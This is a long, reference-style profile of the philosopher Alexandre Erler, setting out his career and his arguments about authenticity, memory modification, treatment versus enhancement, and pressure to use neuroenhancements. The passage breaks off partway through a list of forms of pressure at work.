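# Alexandre Erler: philosopher of human enhancement, authenticity and neurotechnology

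## Who is Alexandre Erler, and what does he study?

Alexandre Erler is a philosopher who studies the ethics of technologies that change people, including drugs that sharpen attention or lift mood, devices that read or stimulate the brain, genome editing and, in his more recent papers, artificial intelligence. He studied in Switzerland and England and is now an associate professor at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University (NYCU) in Taiwan. Much of his work belongs to neuroethics, the ethics of brain research and of interventions in the brain. Since his doctorate he has repeatedly asked whether people who alter their own mood, memory or character by technical means can still be true to themselves. He has also written on how employers, armies, sports bodies and regulators should treat such interventions.

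### Education and posts

Erler began his undergraduate studies in Switzerland with history and English as his main subjects and philosophy as a secondary one, before switching to philosophy, according to *ERLER, Alexandre*, a staff profile from his years at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK). He then took an MA in Philosophy and Literature at the University of East Anglia in Norwich, followed by a BPhil, a taught graduate degree in philosophy, and a DPhil, or doctorate, at Oxford. The Swiss National Science Foundation, the Society for Applied Philosophy and the Berrow Foundation each gave him a scholarship.

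In his doctoral thesis at Lincoln College, *Authenticity and the Ethics of Self-Change*, Erler (2013) asked what the value of being true to oneself implies for people who set out to remake themselves. Roger Crisp, Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu supervised the thesis. Kahane and Savulescu also took part in the debate about enhancement, and Erler disagrees slightly with both of them in the thesis over what "enhancement" means.

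From 2013 to May 2015, Erler was a postdoctoral researcher at the Centre for Research in Ethics at the University of Montreal. He gives these dates in *Alexandre Erler*, his profile for DiDIY, the project that employed him next. DiDIY stands for "digital do-it-yourself", the practice of making things at home or in small workshops with digital tools such as 3D printers. Erler worked on the ethics and risks of this practice at Anatolia College and the American College of Thessaloniki, in Greece, with Vincent C. Müller, a philosopher of artificial intelligence. One of the pieces linked from the profile is about digitally manufactured weapons and whether anyone can control them. Although this subject is not closely related to authenticity, Erler continued to work with Müller after the project ended.

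In 2017 he moved to Hong Kong as a research assistant professor in CUHK's Department of Philosophy, with a joint appointment at the university's Centre for Bioethics. According to his CUHK profile, his research there covered the manipulation of the human genome, artificial intelligence and "neuro-interventions", meaning direct interventions in the brain to improve mental capacities or reduce negative feeling.

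NYCU announced that Erler would join its Institute of Philosophy of Mind and Cognition as an associate professor on 1 February 2022. In its Chinese-language notice, NYCU's *【新進教師】歡迎新聘教師加入心智哲學研究陣容*, the institute welcomed the strength in ethics that he would bring. At the beginning of September 2026, the institute still listed him as an associate professor in NYCU's *Faculty*.

This post is in philosophy, whereas his Hong Kong post was partly in bioethics. His colleagues at NYCU work on the philosophy of language, metaphysics, Wittgenstein, the philosophy of science and Indian philosophy, but some also have interests close to his. The director, Ying-Tung Lin, lists neuroethics, memory and cognitive enhancement among her specialities, and Christopher McCarroll works on memory and personal identity. In a PhilJobs advertisement, *Assistant, Associate, or Full Professor*, the institute also sought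 an analytic philosopher, preferably one working on the ethics of AI and engineering or on the philosophy of medical technology.

Sources differ on where Erler works. In *Alexandre Erler*, a contributor's note attached to an article of 12 January 2022, the Brussels office of the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a German political foundation, lists him at CUHK. That was correct at the time, but he changed jobs about three weeks later. The foundation's Seoul office lists his post in Taiwan in its own note. Some of his publications carry a Taipei address and others one in Hsinchu; NYCU has campuses in both cities.

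### Enhancement and treatment

Philosophers in this debate use "enhancement" more narrowly than in ordinary speech, where it can mean any improvement. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller 2025), a chapter that first appeared in a Routledge handbook in 2023, defines human enhancement as a technological intervention that improves some aspect of a person's functioning beyond what people consider normal, gives the person a capability that normal, unenhanced humans do not have, or does both. A pill that let a healthy surgeon concentrate for thirty hours would be an enhancement of the first kind, and an implant that let its owner see infrared light would be one of the second.

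In the thesis, Erler reserved the term "enhancement technologies" for interventions that depend on industrially produced artefacts, such as pills and electrodes. Psychotherapy and meditation can also improve mood and concentration, and hardly anyone objects to them, so he excluded them from the term but still discussed these older methods for comparison.

Most of the debate assumes a distinction between enhancement and treatment. Treatment restores or maintains health, or what writers on the subject call normal functioning, while enhancement takes a person beyond it. Rebuilding a face after an accident is treatment, for example, while reshaping a healthy face to make it more attractive is enhancement. The same drug can be used for either. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) is a treatment for a child with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, but an enhancement for a healthy student who takes it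 before an exam. Many people see treatments as morally unobjectionable, apart from worries about who can get them, and enhancements as morally suspect.

Erler keeps the distinction as a conceptual tool but doubts the moral weight that others give it. Erler and Müller also point out that an intervention can belong on both sides, and they call such hybrids "therapeutic enhancements". Their example is the COVID-19 vaccines. Vaccination is meant to protect health, but it works by giving people an immunity that is not part of the normal human condition, which meets the second half of the definition. Anyone who wanted to forbid enhancement as such would have to make an exception for vaccines.

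It can also be hard to tell what is "normal" for a given person. In *Listening to Prozac*, the psychiatrist Peter Kramer described patients who took the antidepressant for depression or obsessive-compulsive personality disorder and asked to stay on it after their symptoms had gone. Shy, tentative people became confident and decisive, and Kramer thought some of them had become "better than well". He coined the phrase "cosmetic psychopharmacology" for the use of such drugs by people with no disorder. Erler is cautious about these cases. Kramer also reported that a number of the patients had dysthymia, a chronic form of depression. A person who has been mildly depressed since youth may never have known an ordinary mood, so the drug could have brought some of these patients to normal for the first time rather than beyond it.

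In 2013, Erler warned that reliable data on how common the cosmetic use of drugs was were hard to find. He cited an informal 2008 survey by the journal *Nature*, in which one in five respondents reported taking drugs for non-medical reasons to improve their focus, concentration or memory, and a 2006 study that put lifetime illicit use of stimulants among college students at 8.3 per cent. The figures differ partly because different groups answered different questions.

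As Erler and Müller use the word, calling something an enhancement doesn't imply that it is good. Savulescu, Kahane and Anders Sandberg had distinguished functional enhancement, which improves a particular capacity such as memory, from human enhancement, which tends to raise a person's well-being. A sharper memory that made its owner miserable would be a functional enhancement but not a human one. Erler proposed adding a third sense, in which an enhancement allows someone to lead a better life. He thinks this differs from well-being because a life can go well for the person living it and still be ethically questionable. He called the disagreement minor, but his third sense allows for the possibility that authenticity could be part of a good life even when it doesn't make a person happier.

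### Why authenticity became an issue

Erler starts from a broad sense of authenticity as being true to oneself. The philosopher Charles Taylor argued in *The Ethics of Authenticity* (1991) that many people in contemporary Western culture hold it as an ideal, and Erler lists what they commonly take it to require: expressing their real feelings and opinions, presenting themselves to others as they are, living by their deepest values, taking responsibility for their choices, and resisting pressure to reshape themselves for money or approval. Popular culture often praises people for being authentic, such as an actress who turns down cosmetic surgery that would help her career, and criticizes those who aren't, such as a band that softens its sound because the record company asked. In hospitals, doctors may give a patient's refusal of treatment more or less weight depending on whether they think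 it is authentically the patient's own.

These requirements may not be the same, since someone can be candid about having abandoned every value they once held. Erler came to think that authenticity has several senses, and much of his philosophical work distinguishes between them.

The President's Council on Bioethics, an advisory body to the US president, and the bioethicist Carl Elliott did much to apply the ideal to enhancement. In its 2003 report *Beyond Therapy*, the Council wrote that people who use enhancements to become better, or to like themselves better, risk "turning into someone else", confounding the identity they had gained through natural gifts and genuinely lived experience. Elliott, who in Erler's judgement had probably written more about the matter than anyone, suggested in 1999 that the trouble with enhancement might lie less in improving oneself than in changing oneself.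 He wrote that making a man cleverer, or giving him a different personality or even a new face, means "transforming him into a new person".

Elliott's worry differs in kind from the other standard objections. If enhancement would widen social inequality, a government could subsidise it. If a drug is dangerous, chemists may find a safer one. But Elliott's worry would apply even to a pill that was safe, free and willingly taken, because the change itself troubles him. That makes it potentially the most far-reaching objection, but it is also hard to pin down. Nobody supposes that a patient who becomes more outgoing on Prozac has ceased to exist and been replaced by someone else. "Identity" and "new person" must therefore mean something else in these passages, and Erler complains that the terms are ambiguous. He adds that Elliott is ambivalent and may not fully endorse the objection he describes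 so well.

Erler uses the term "authenticity objection" for the view that concern for authenticity makes all use of enhancement technologies morally problematic. He rejects this view. On the DiDIY profile, he summarized his position: worries about authenticity and identity are justified in some specific cases, but they do not justify rejecting all enhancement, even of a radical kind.

### Publications and collaborators

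Erler has developed these views almost entirely in short and medium-length pieces. PhilArchive, an open archive of philosophy, had 34 entries under his name in February 2025. The earliest, a 2006 paper on the definition of art and a 2008 paper on moral relativism, predate his interest in enhancement. His reputation rests mainly on the full-length articles that followed, which cover memory modification, the treatment-enhancement distinction in public policy, brain stimulation in endurance sport and other subjects. He has also written encyclopedia entries in English, an essay on authenticity in French, and book chapters, including a thirty-page one on pressure to use brain enhancements at work. His one book is a volume he co-edited, *Future-Human.Life* (2017). NeoHumanitas, a think tank for public debate on new technologies in Switzerland and beyond, published it, and Erler had sat on its committee.

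About a dozen of the entries are commentaries, most of them two or three pages long. Bioethics journals often print a "target" article with brief responses from other scholars, and Erler has written such responses on stimulants and social disadvantage, deep brain stimulation, embryo research, genome editing and the use of language models in academic writing. He typically accepts part of someone else's proposal, then focuses on a distinction or a practical difficulty. The thesis and the longer articles are the places to look for a full theory of his own.

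Erler's most cited work is "Does Memory Modification Threaten Our Authenticity?", which appeared online in 2010 and in the journal *Neuroethics* in 2011. PhilArchive counted 43 citations to it. In June 2026, his page in NYCU's research directory, *Erler 艾力* (the characters are his Chinese name), listed 30 outputs between 2011 and 2026, 329 citations and an h-index of 10, meaning that ten of his papers had at least ten citations each.

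Erler's collaborations follow the stages of his career fairly closely. With Tony Hope, an Oxford medical ethicist, he wrote "Mental Disorder and the Concept of Authenticity" (2014), on how people with conditions such as anorexia and bipolar disorder think about their real selves, and a reply to two critics. With Vardit Ravitsky, a bioethicist then in Montreal, he published a 2015 commentary on drugs that improve academic performance. He began working with Müller in Thessaloniki, and together they wrote a chapter on military research into enhancement (2021) as well as the one on AI. In 2020 he and Cynthia Forlini wrote the entry on neuroenhancement for the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. While in Hong Kong, he also contributed to group papers on the science of ageing and on discrimination in responses to COVID-19.

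Erler's largest and most recent collaboration concerns human brain organoids, small three-dimensional structures that scientists grow from human stem cells to model parts of the developing brain. He joined a group around the ethicist Tsutomu Sawai for a 2022 survey of the ethical issues, and again for a 2025 review whose authors also included Savulescu, his former supervisor. Ishida, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research*, then set out the consensus of a working group from the Asia-Pacific region. Erler is one of the paper's thirty authors, so it is poor evidence of his own views. In 2023 and 2024, he had published responses to articles on AI by two of the others, Andrea Lavazza and Sebastian Porsdam Mann.

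No single list of his work is complete. The departmental list on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, stops at 2024, so it lacks the organoid papers from 2025 and 2026. Neither that list nor PhilArchive includes *Memory Erasure and the Objection from Truthfulness* (Erler, 2022), which is one of his longest articles and among the first to carry the Taiwanese affiliation. The journal accepted it on 1 February 2022, the day he started at NYCU.

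While in Hong Kong, Erler was planning a book on the questions of identity and authenticity that neuro-interventions raise. His CUHK profile describes it as partly inspired by his dissertation. PhilArchive listed no such book in February 2025, and it doesn't appear in later records. Because these records have gaps, they could have missed it, though a book is harder to overlook than an article. His dissertation is still the only place where he sets out his account of authenticity at length.

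## What does Erler mean by being true to oneself?

Philosophers have two main accounts of what being true to oneself requires. On a self-creation account, people live authentically when they live by the values they endorse, and they may remake themselves as thoroughly as those values justify. Jean-Paul Sartre held a radical version of this view. On a self-discovery account, which goes back to Johann Gottfried Herder and the Romantics, people already have a self to which they should be faithful. Erler thinks the two accounts fundamentally disagree about whether a trait that someone rejects can still help determine what an authentic life is for that person. He thinks it can, so he defends a self-discovery account. He does not accept that the self must be inborn or unchangeable, though critics often attach these ideas to such accounts.

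### Why self-creation is not enough

Erler draws the simplest self-creation account from Harry Frankfurt, although Frankfurt seldom used the word "authenticity". Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order attitudes towards those desires, such as wishing not to want one. On this account, people act authentically when they identify "wholeheartedly" with the desire they act on, without ambivalence or conflict among their second-order attitudes. Erler imagines two smokers who each accept a cigarette at a party. Akratic wants to give up, and so does not act authentically on Frankfurt's account. Rebel does, because she has decided that pleasure is worth a shorter life.

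Another of Erler's characters, Indoctrinated, is a problem for this account. A sect has brainwashed him, and for ten years he obeys its guru wholeheartedly. His relatives then get him away for two weeks, he thinks critically about his situation, and he leaves the sect. On Frankfurt's account, his ten years of obedience were authentic.

The bioethicist David DeGrazia can avoid this result. He holds that people act autonomously if they do what they prefer, have that preference because they identify with it, and would not, on careful reflection, feel alienated from the main influences that led them to identify with it. He thinks authenticity also requires honesty with oneself and others. His example of someone who fails this test is an East Coast schoolboy who puts on a southern accent to impress a girl from Louisiana.

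Erler prefers DeGrazia's account to Frankfurt's but thinks that both go wrong in four further cases:

- Unconfident is a composer with groundbreaking ideas who is too timid to use them, and imitates his teacher instead.
- Opportunist is a composer who believes in his own ideas but drops them to win the same teacher's support.
- Penitent is a gay man whose religious group condemns homosexuality. He shares its beliefs, suppresses his desires and marries a woman.
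- Ex-gay is like Penitent, except that he undergoes a therapy that makes him heterosexual. The therapy is fictional, and Erler notes that real attempts of this kind tend to cause psychological harm.

Erler stipulates that all four men act wholeheartedly, honestly and autonomously. Frankfurt and DeGrazia would then have no grounds for calling any of them inauthentic, but Erler expects many people to do so.

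A defender of self-creation could reply that nobody who accepts such an intolerant doctrine is really autonomous. The philosopher Paul Benson argued similarly about women who accept the norm that they should look attractive to men. Erler thinks this makes autonomy too much like wisdom, since a person can be an autonomous opportunist or hold an irrational belief autonomously. He also thinks people can act authentically without acting autonomously. Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to hand over Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but finds that he can't. He acts against his considered judgement, but Erler thinks he expresses a loyalty and humaneness that are truly his.

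This argument depends heavily on the reader's intuitions about the cases. Erler acknowledges that DeGrazia could call Ex-gay's choice authentic and still criticize him morally, for instance for complicity with unjust norms. A reader who finds that description adequate has little reason to abandon the self-creation view.

### Seven conditions for a true self

To defend self-discovery, Erler has to explain what the true self is. He starts from narrative identity, the set of features that answers the question "who is she?", and gives four conditions for a feature to belong to it:

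1. It is genuine. A swindler who pretends to be honest does not have honesty as part of his identity, though a talent for pretence may be.
2. It is stable, and usually lasts at least a few years. Someone who converts to Catholicism and gives it up after several weeks has not made it part of her identity.
3. It is distinctive. Being Canadian helps to pick a person out, but having lungs does not.
4. It has a significant impact on the person's life, or would have one if the person expressed it. Erler adds the second clause to cover undiscovered talents and repressed desires.

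A feature belongs to the true self, the most fundamental part of narrative identity, if it also meets three more conditions:

5. It is more than an appearance. A gentle man may have a face that looks aggressive, and this may be part of his identity, but it is not part of his true self.
6. It depends only on the person's intrinsic properties. Louis XVI was king only as long as other people treated him as one, so kingship does not qualify.
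7. It would survive critical reflection on its origins. Nora, in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, stops wanting to be a docile wife once she sees where that wish came from.

The last condition concerns whether the person would lose the trait, not whether she would still endorse it. Erler imagines a man who decides that his belief in God came from a constricting education but can't stop believing. The belief may still be part of his true self.

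None of the seven conditions requires a trait to be good. Here Erler departs from ordinary thinking, as studied by Joshua Knobe and colleagues. In one of their experiments, participants read about people who had changed their lives, such as a gay man who stopped sleeping with men and married a woman, or a sexist who came to favour equality. Conservatives and liberals were each more likely to see the true self emerging in changes that their own side approves of. Erler thinks such approval is a poor guide to who someone really is, because relying on it would mean that a serial killer's sadism could never be part of his true self.

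His own analysis also has the awkward consequence that an unwilling alcoholic's addiction can be part of his true self. Recovering addicts often regard the addiction as separate from who they are. Erler accepts that this belief may help them recover, but he doesn't think it is the most accurate description of them. He also concedes that the sixth condition may be more Western than universal, citing the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's report that the Balinese regard their social roles as the essence of their true selves.

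Marya Schechtman and, in his later work, DeGrazia offer a narrative alternative, in which people's identity consists in the story they tell about themselves, provided it is realistic enough. Erler thinks this story is only one aspect of identity. If a woman has a talent for chess for years before she discovers it, he thinks the talent is part of who she is during those years, even though it isn't in her story.

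### Two definitions and a disputed case

On Erler's account, the true self can contain conflicting traits. In the Ex-gay case, the man's true self includes both his sexual orientation and his religious convictions, so he can't decide what to do just by trying to be true to himself. Erler concludes that such cases require judging which traits are worth expressing or keeping, and he builds that judgement into two definitions.

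The expression definition describes authenticity as "the intrinsically valuable expression of one's true self". People act inauthentically if they fail to express some part of their true self when expressing it would have been valuable for its own sake.

Under the preservation definition, authenticity means keeping one's true self unchanged when its traits are valuable and keeping them deserves praise, for instance because it shows self-respect. People who change such traits act inauthentically.

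Both definitions include the same rule for conflicts between two valuable ways of being faithful to oneself. Each is authentic prima facie (as far as it goes), but the more valuable one is authentic "full stop". If they are equally valuable, both are.

Ex-gay's choice is authentic on Frankfurt's account, because he has no second thoughts, and on DeGrazia's, because he is open about his past and would still accept the influences behind his choice after careful reflection. Erler grants that Ex-gay shows moral integrity by acting on sincere convictions, which makes the choice prima facie authentic. Ex-gay's life after the therapy can't be called inauthentic under the expression definition either, since he no longer has a homosexual orientation to express. Erler therefore has to rely on the preservation definition to argue that Ex-gay is inauthentic.

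Ex-gay's case is difficult because a heterosexual relationship can be just as valuable as a homosexual one, so he seems to exchange one valuable trait for another. Erler borrows part of his answer from the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, who argued that people have a reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, even if they could replace them with something of equal or greater value. Erler adds that Ex-gay lacks self-respect because he fails to appreciate a part of himself that could be the basis of a good life, and concludes that his choice is inauthentic overall.

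Erler accepts that Ex-gay will eventually acquire a new true self, and that he may then live more authentically than he did while repressing his desires. But Erler thinks the inauthentic choice would still taint this later life. If Ex-gay came to reject his group's doctrine, reversing the therapy could be authentic. But if he had a wife and children by then, honouring his commitment to them might be more authentic.

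Erler compares the three accounts across all these cases and adds two more smokers, Influenceable and Ex-rebel. Influenceable, swayed by carefree friends, gives up trying to quit and regrets it within days. Ex-rebel smoked out of conviction in her twenties and changed her outlook in her thirties.

| Character | Frankfurt's account | DeGrazia's account | Erler's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akratic and Influenceable | Inauthentic | Inauthentic | Inauthentic |
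| Indoctrinated | Authentic | Inauthentic | Neither |
| Rebel and Ex-rebel | Authentic | Authentic | Neither |
| Unconfident, Opportunist, Penitent and Ex-gay | Authentic | Authentic | Inauthentic |

Erler judges some people neither authentic nor inauthentic because he treats "authentic" as a term of praise. He sees little to praise in a smoker who consistently indulges herself. Indoctrinated's wish to obey the guru is too shallow to be part of his true self, but he did not knowingly betray himself.

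On Erler's account, none of the nine characters makes an authentic choice. He replies that he chose several of them to illustrate inauthenticity, and that those who act inauthentically would have acted authentically by making the opposite choice for the right reasons. He also thinks an admirable quality should be hard to achieve. That requirement explains his severe verdicts on the composers better than his verdict on Rebel, who is plainly doing what she believes in, as the phrase is ordinarily understood.

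Erler partly concedes this. He thinks people use the word "authenticity" to ask different questions, so he calls it a "mongrel concept", a phrase the philosopher Ned Block had applied to consciousness. One such question is whether a decision is really the person's own, and he thinks Frankfurt and DeGrazia answer that better than he does. His account addresses whether people are expressing what is good in themselves.

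The other main objection is that his verdicts depend on contested values. A member of Ex-gay's congregation could accept both definitions, judge that resisting homosexuality is more valuable than expressing it, and conclude that Ex-gay is a model of authenticity. Erler welcomes this result because he thinks it explains why liberals and conservatives disagree about such cases. But it also means that the definitions can't settle the disagreement. In his conclusion he says that worries about enhancement are often clearer in other terms, such as self-respect or the preservation of existing value, which makes it less clear what the word "authenticity" adds.

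### Does the choice of account matter?

The philosopher Neil Levy argued in 2011 that the debate about enhancement doesn't need to settle the dispute between self-creation and self-discovery. He compared people who take drugs such as Prozac for enhancement with people who undergo sex reassignment surgery because they feel they are, say, women trapped in men's bodies. Surgery helps these patients become who they already are, so even on a self-discovery account a technology can promote authenticity. Levy thought the same was true of the drugs.

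Erler agrees that self-discovery gives no reason to condemn all enhancement, but he rejects the comparison. On his view, the patient's gender identity is already part of her true self before the operation, whereas an unhappy introvert who takes a drug to become outgoing has no hidden extroversion for the drug to reveal, only a wish to be different. Erler points out that a drug that raised someone's IQ by 80 points would not reveal who that person already was, however much they wanted the result. The introvert's choice could still be authentic if the life he wanted was valuable enough, but not if he was giving in to questionable social pressure. On a self-creation account, the drug promotes his authenticity simply by helping him live up to his ideal. Erler concludes that people have more reason to worry about particular enhancements if they accept self-discovery.

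Erler finds self-creation more relevant to public regulation, and self-discovery perhaps more important to the personal question of how to live. In an encyclopedia entry, *Authenticity* (2014), he considers a gifted artist who refuses life-saving treatment. Few people would force treatment on her so that she could go on expressing her true self, though a friend might appeal to her gifts to try to change her mind.

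Mental disorder is a harder case for both accounts. Ineke Bolt and Maartje Schermer interviewed adults with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), some of whom felt more themselves on medication and others less. Some of those who felt less authentic still took it because it helped them at work, and stopped when they could. Before writing about such questions with Erler in 2014, Tony Hope interviewed women with anorexia, and he and his colleagues found reasons to doubt that the illness belonged to the true self. Bipolar disorder raises a different problem, because a person's moods may change too often to meet Erler's condition of stability. In his thesis, Erler replies that the disposition to severe mood swings can itself be stable. He also allows that a person might have several true selves in succession if each phase lasts long enough.

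In *Authenticity*, Erler leaves open whether a disorder can be part of the authentic self. He observes that patients who fear losing part of themselves don't always assume that the part has any value beyond being part of them. This fits poorly with his preservation definition, which counts a loss as inauthentic only if the trait was valuable.

### Editing memories

Erler had first tried out his account on memory. In *Does Memory Modification Threaten Our Authenticity?* (2010), he treated authenticity as a virtue, that of staying faithful to one's true self where this is valuable for its own sake. By 2013 he no longer thought it had to be a virtue, because a person can make an authentic choice without having a reliable disposition to make such choices. The paper presents four scenarios:

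- Lady Macbeth, an example he took from the President's Council on Bioethics, edits her memory to escape her guilt over King Duncan's murder. In one version she erases the memory, and in the other she only dulls its emotional force.
- Elisabeth, or Liz, resents the classmates who bullied her. She dulls her memories of school, stops expecting an apology and makes friends with some of them.
- Carl suffered years of abuse and became a violent criminal. In exchange for parole, he lets doctors erase and replace his memories of the abuse and of his worst crimes.
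- Solomon, a journalist, takes memory-enhancing drugs and then can't forget his smallest failures, so his self-esteem collapses.

Erler judges that all four end up living inauthentically. Solomon's case worries him least, because it involves a side effect that a better drug might not have. Solomon's choice to take the drug was even authentic, since he was acting on a commitment to improve himself. Carl and the Lady Macbeth who erases her memory deceive themselves about what they have done, which DeGrazia's honesty condition already rules out. DeGrazia has more trouble explaining what is inauthentic about the Lady Macbeth who remembers the murder but no longer minds it. Erler argues that she is inauthentic because she has a reason to feel guilty and has disabled her disposition to respond to it.

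Only Erler's account makes Liz's choice inauthentic. Her friend Sonya suffered similar bullying, shrugged it off and forgave everyone. Erler thinks both women's reactions are reasonable, so Liz does not acquire a false belief when she comes to forgive. But her sensitivity is a valuable part of who she is, and it gives her a reason to withhold forgiveness until someone apologizes. By dulling her memories, she exchanges her own reasonable response for someone else's. Erler's objection is not to the use of technology, since he would say the same if she achieved this by repeating positive mantras every day.

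It is less clear how much this reason weighs. If Sonya's response is just as reasonable and Liz would be happier with it, many readers will think she is free to choose it. Erler leaves open whether her well-being outweighs authenticity, and he opposes a ban on memory editing. He suggests only that doctors might have grounds to refuse or discourage "cosmetic" requests like hers.

Erler's 2022 article on memory erasure focuses on truthful living, which he treats as one sense of authenticity. It can mean being clear-eyed (having accurate beliefs about one's own life) or presenting oneself accurately to others. The two are connected because people who have erased part of their past may unintentionally mislead others about it. He examines the objection that truthful living gives people a strong reason not to erase reasonably accurate memories, and that this reason is decisive unless the memory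 causes a disorder such as post-traumatic stress. When he wrote, selectively erasing people's conscious memories was still speculative, though researchers had removed conditioned fear memories in mice.

Some critics reply that memory is too unreliable for erasure to make much difference. Marijn Kroes and Rain Livoja wrote that people accurately remember only about 30 per cent of distressing events such as the Challenger disaster. Erler checked one of the studies they cited, in which people recalled how they had heard the news two and a half years earlier, and found an average score of 2.95 out of 7, or about 42 per cent. A study of memories of the 11 September attacks found about 70 per cent accuracy after three years. Erler also argues that even a low average does not make most memories false, because a memory can be right about the gist and wrong about details, and some people remember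 far better than others. He thinks the sceptics go too far, since living truthfully requires only reasonable accuracy.

Erler is more sympathetic to critics who say that other values can outweigh truthfulness even when nobody is ill. He adapts an example from the philosopher Walter Glannon, in which a young scientist makes a humiliating mistake at a conference. If the scientist keeps the memory, it may drive him to do important work. If he erases it, he will achieve less but live with much less anguish. Keeping it might be the better choice, but it would be harsh to call erasing it wrong. Erler largely agrees, and concludes that erasing memories for non-medical reasons is often less than ideal but not impermissible. He also expects practical and social constraints to reduce, but not remove, the threat to truthful living.

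## Which enhancements and brain interventions does Erler defend?

Erler defends a wide range of enhancements, nearly always with conditions. He argues that no general objection rules out drugs or devices that change people's mood, personality, moral character or performance at work, but he describes circumstances in which he would object. He made his argument about authenticity in the last part of his thesis and turned to public policy in later papers.

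### Are drug-induced traits fake?

Erler argues that a trait that lasts only because someone keeps taking a pill can still meet all seven of his conditions for belonging to the true self. Many of Kramer's patients lost their new confidence when they stopped taking Prozac, which could suggest that it was never really theirs. Erler replies that a chess player would also lose her skill if she stopped practising, and nobody calls the skill fake. He accepts the odd consequence that if a healthy person had taken Prozac since childhood and grown up confident, the confident self would be their true self, and self-respect might give them a reason to stay on the drug.

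A more serious objection concerns how the change comes about. Neil Levy distinguished indirect interventions, which change people's minds through evidence and argument, from direct ones, which act on the brain. Kramer's patient Tess became confident and popular on Prozac. Erler imagines her working with a coach instead, making better friends, finding a loyal partner and concluding from this that she was worth knowing. On Prozac, she became confident first, without any new evidence.

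To assess the objection, Erler borrows Guy Kahane's distinction between responding to a reason and merely conforming to it. A man steals a suitcase from his grandfather and drives away delighted because he thinks it is full of money. The suitcase is empty, but his grandfather has just decided to give him the same sum for his birthday. The thief is cheerful and has a good reason to be, so he conforms to that reason, but he isn't responding to it because he doesn't know about the gift. Perhaps a drug can likewise only make Tess conform to her reasons, not respond to them.

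Erler sees no reason to think so. People's ability to respond to reasons depends on their brains, so a brain intervention could improve it. He cites a 2010 experiment in which Roi Cohen Kadosh and colleagues improved people's mathematical ability by passing a weak electric current through part of the brain. The participants still had to do the calculations themselves. In the same way, a painful past may have damaged Tess's basic sense of her own worth, and Prozac may have let her appreciate evidence she already had. Her relapse doesn't refute this, since she may have had the ability only while on the drug.

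This shows that such a drug is possible, but not that Prozac is one. Kramer thought Prozac could make people "hyperthymic", or constantly sunny and energetic, and the psychiatrist Hagop Akiskal described hyperthymic people as sometimes overconfident and boastful. A drug that raised a person's self-esteem regardless of what she had done would disconnect her feelings from her reasons. Erler takes this risk seriously, but he would call the resulting happiness "misguided" rather than inauthentic, because the person really is happy.

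He reasons similarly about moral enhancement, the use of technology to improve people's moral capacities. Philosophers disagree about whether moral insight comes from reason or from feelings such as empathy, but both depend on the brain. If the hormone oxytocin helped a sadist appreciate his duties to others, Erler would count this as fully authentic. A drug could also remove an obstacle to living by values that someone already holds. Many people who sincerely reject racism still show unconscious bias, and taking a drug to get rid of it could express their commitment to equality.

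In 2013 the evidence for such drugs was slight, and Erler called most of the techniques speculative. Studies suggested that oxytocin mainly increased empathy towards people in one's own group, which could lead someone to treat outsiders worse. Oxytocin might also make people docile or gullible without making them wiser. Erler therefore warned against relying on these drugs without other methods, such as moral education.

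### When Erler objects

Erler's own objections concern what people give up. He imagines a shy woman who campaigns against world poverty and takes Prozac to become a better speaker. The drug works, but it numbs her moral sensibility, an effect that Kramer reported in some patients. She decides that she has been too self-sacrificing and becomes a well-paid spokeswoman for a tobacco company. If she wholeheartedly endorses her new outlook, Frankfurt has no grounds for calling it inauthentic, and DeGrazia tentatively gives priority to the later attitudes in a similar case. Erler finds the change troubling because she has lost a character of high moral worth.

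He makes a related case for neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions. James Hughes, a transhumanist, had cited research that linked happiness to better health, stronger marriages and higher pay, and recommended using technology to make people happier. Erler points out that these links are correlations. He also cites a 2007 study by Shigehiro Oishi, Ed Diener and colleagues, in which the happiest people did better than slightly less happy people in close relationships and volunteering, but worse in income, education and political participation. He also doubts that a hyperthymic (persistently cheerful and energetic) person could have written *Macbeth*. He concludes that people who express their melancholy in valuable ways have a reason to keep it, though other reasons may outweigh this one, and that people whom it merely hampers have no such reason. However, his examples of gloomy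 artists have the same weakness he finds in Hughes's data, since they show that melancholy can accompany great work but not that it helps produce it.

Erler criticizes a change of personality on moral grounds only if it shows a lack of self-respect, as when an introvert takes a drug because he thinks his quietness makes him a "loser", or treats a new personality as lightly as a new shirt. Erler would not forbid either choice, but would rather challenge the social preference for cheerful extroverts behind them. He also describes a case in which a drug makes someone more authentic. A sociable, funny woman has always hidden her humour because harsh parents convinced her that she was boring, and Prozac frees her to show it.

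### Medical needs and "expensive tastes"

In a 2017 article in *Bioethics*, Erler criticized a common argument for basing public policy on the treatment-enhancement distinction. On this argument, policy should favour treatments and presume against enhancements because treatments meet genuine medical needs, whereas enhancements satisfy mere preferences or "expensive tastes". According to the abstract on PhilArchive, he keeps the distinction itself and some of its supporters' ethical principles.

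Erler rejects the assumption that enhancements can rarely meet medical needs. Vaccines are a counterexample, as is laser surgery that corrects short sight and leaves the patient with better than 20/20 vision. He later added genetic vaccination, citing but not endorsing He Jiankui's attempt to make children resistant to HIV by editing embryos. If an intervention can both enhance people and meet a medical need, a general presumption against enhancement will sometimes deny people a medical benefit. Erler calls this prejudice against enhancement "treatment fetishism".

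The philosopher Norman Daniels thinks the distinction between treatment and enhancement is reasonably clear despite some grey areas and hard cases. A supporter could go further and redefine treatment to cover everything that meets a medical need, including vaccines. But officials would then have to identify the need before calling something a treatment, so the label would no longer guide them. Erler concludes that none of the reformulations he considers fully succeeds, although he grants that the distinction has some moral force. His examples do not show that a healthy student who wants Ritalin has any claim on public money.

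Other writers reach similar conclusions about policy. *Well-being and enhancement*, a 2025 paper that cites Erler's article, notes that health systems cannot always provide even clearly disease-related interventions, because resources are scarce or the risks are high. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* notes that regulators can't simply list enhancement technologies, because the same intervention can be used for treatment or enhancement.

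### Pressure to enhance at work

Even people who choose enhancements freely may put pressure on others to use them. Erler (2020), in *Neuroenhancement, Coercion, and Neo-Luddism*, distinguishes three forms that such pressure could take:

- Compulsion leaves people no choice, as when a government secretly adds a drug to the water supply.
- Direct coercion comes from someone in authority who expects people to enhance themselves, such as an employer who puts the requirement in a job advertisement or merely hints at it.
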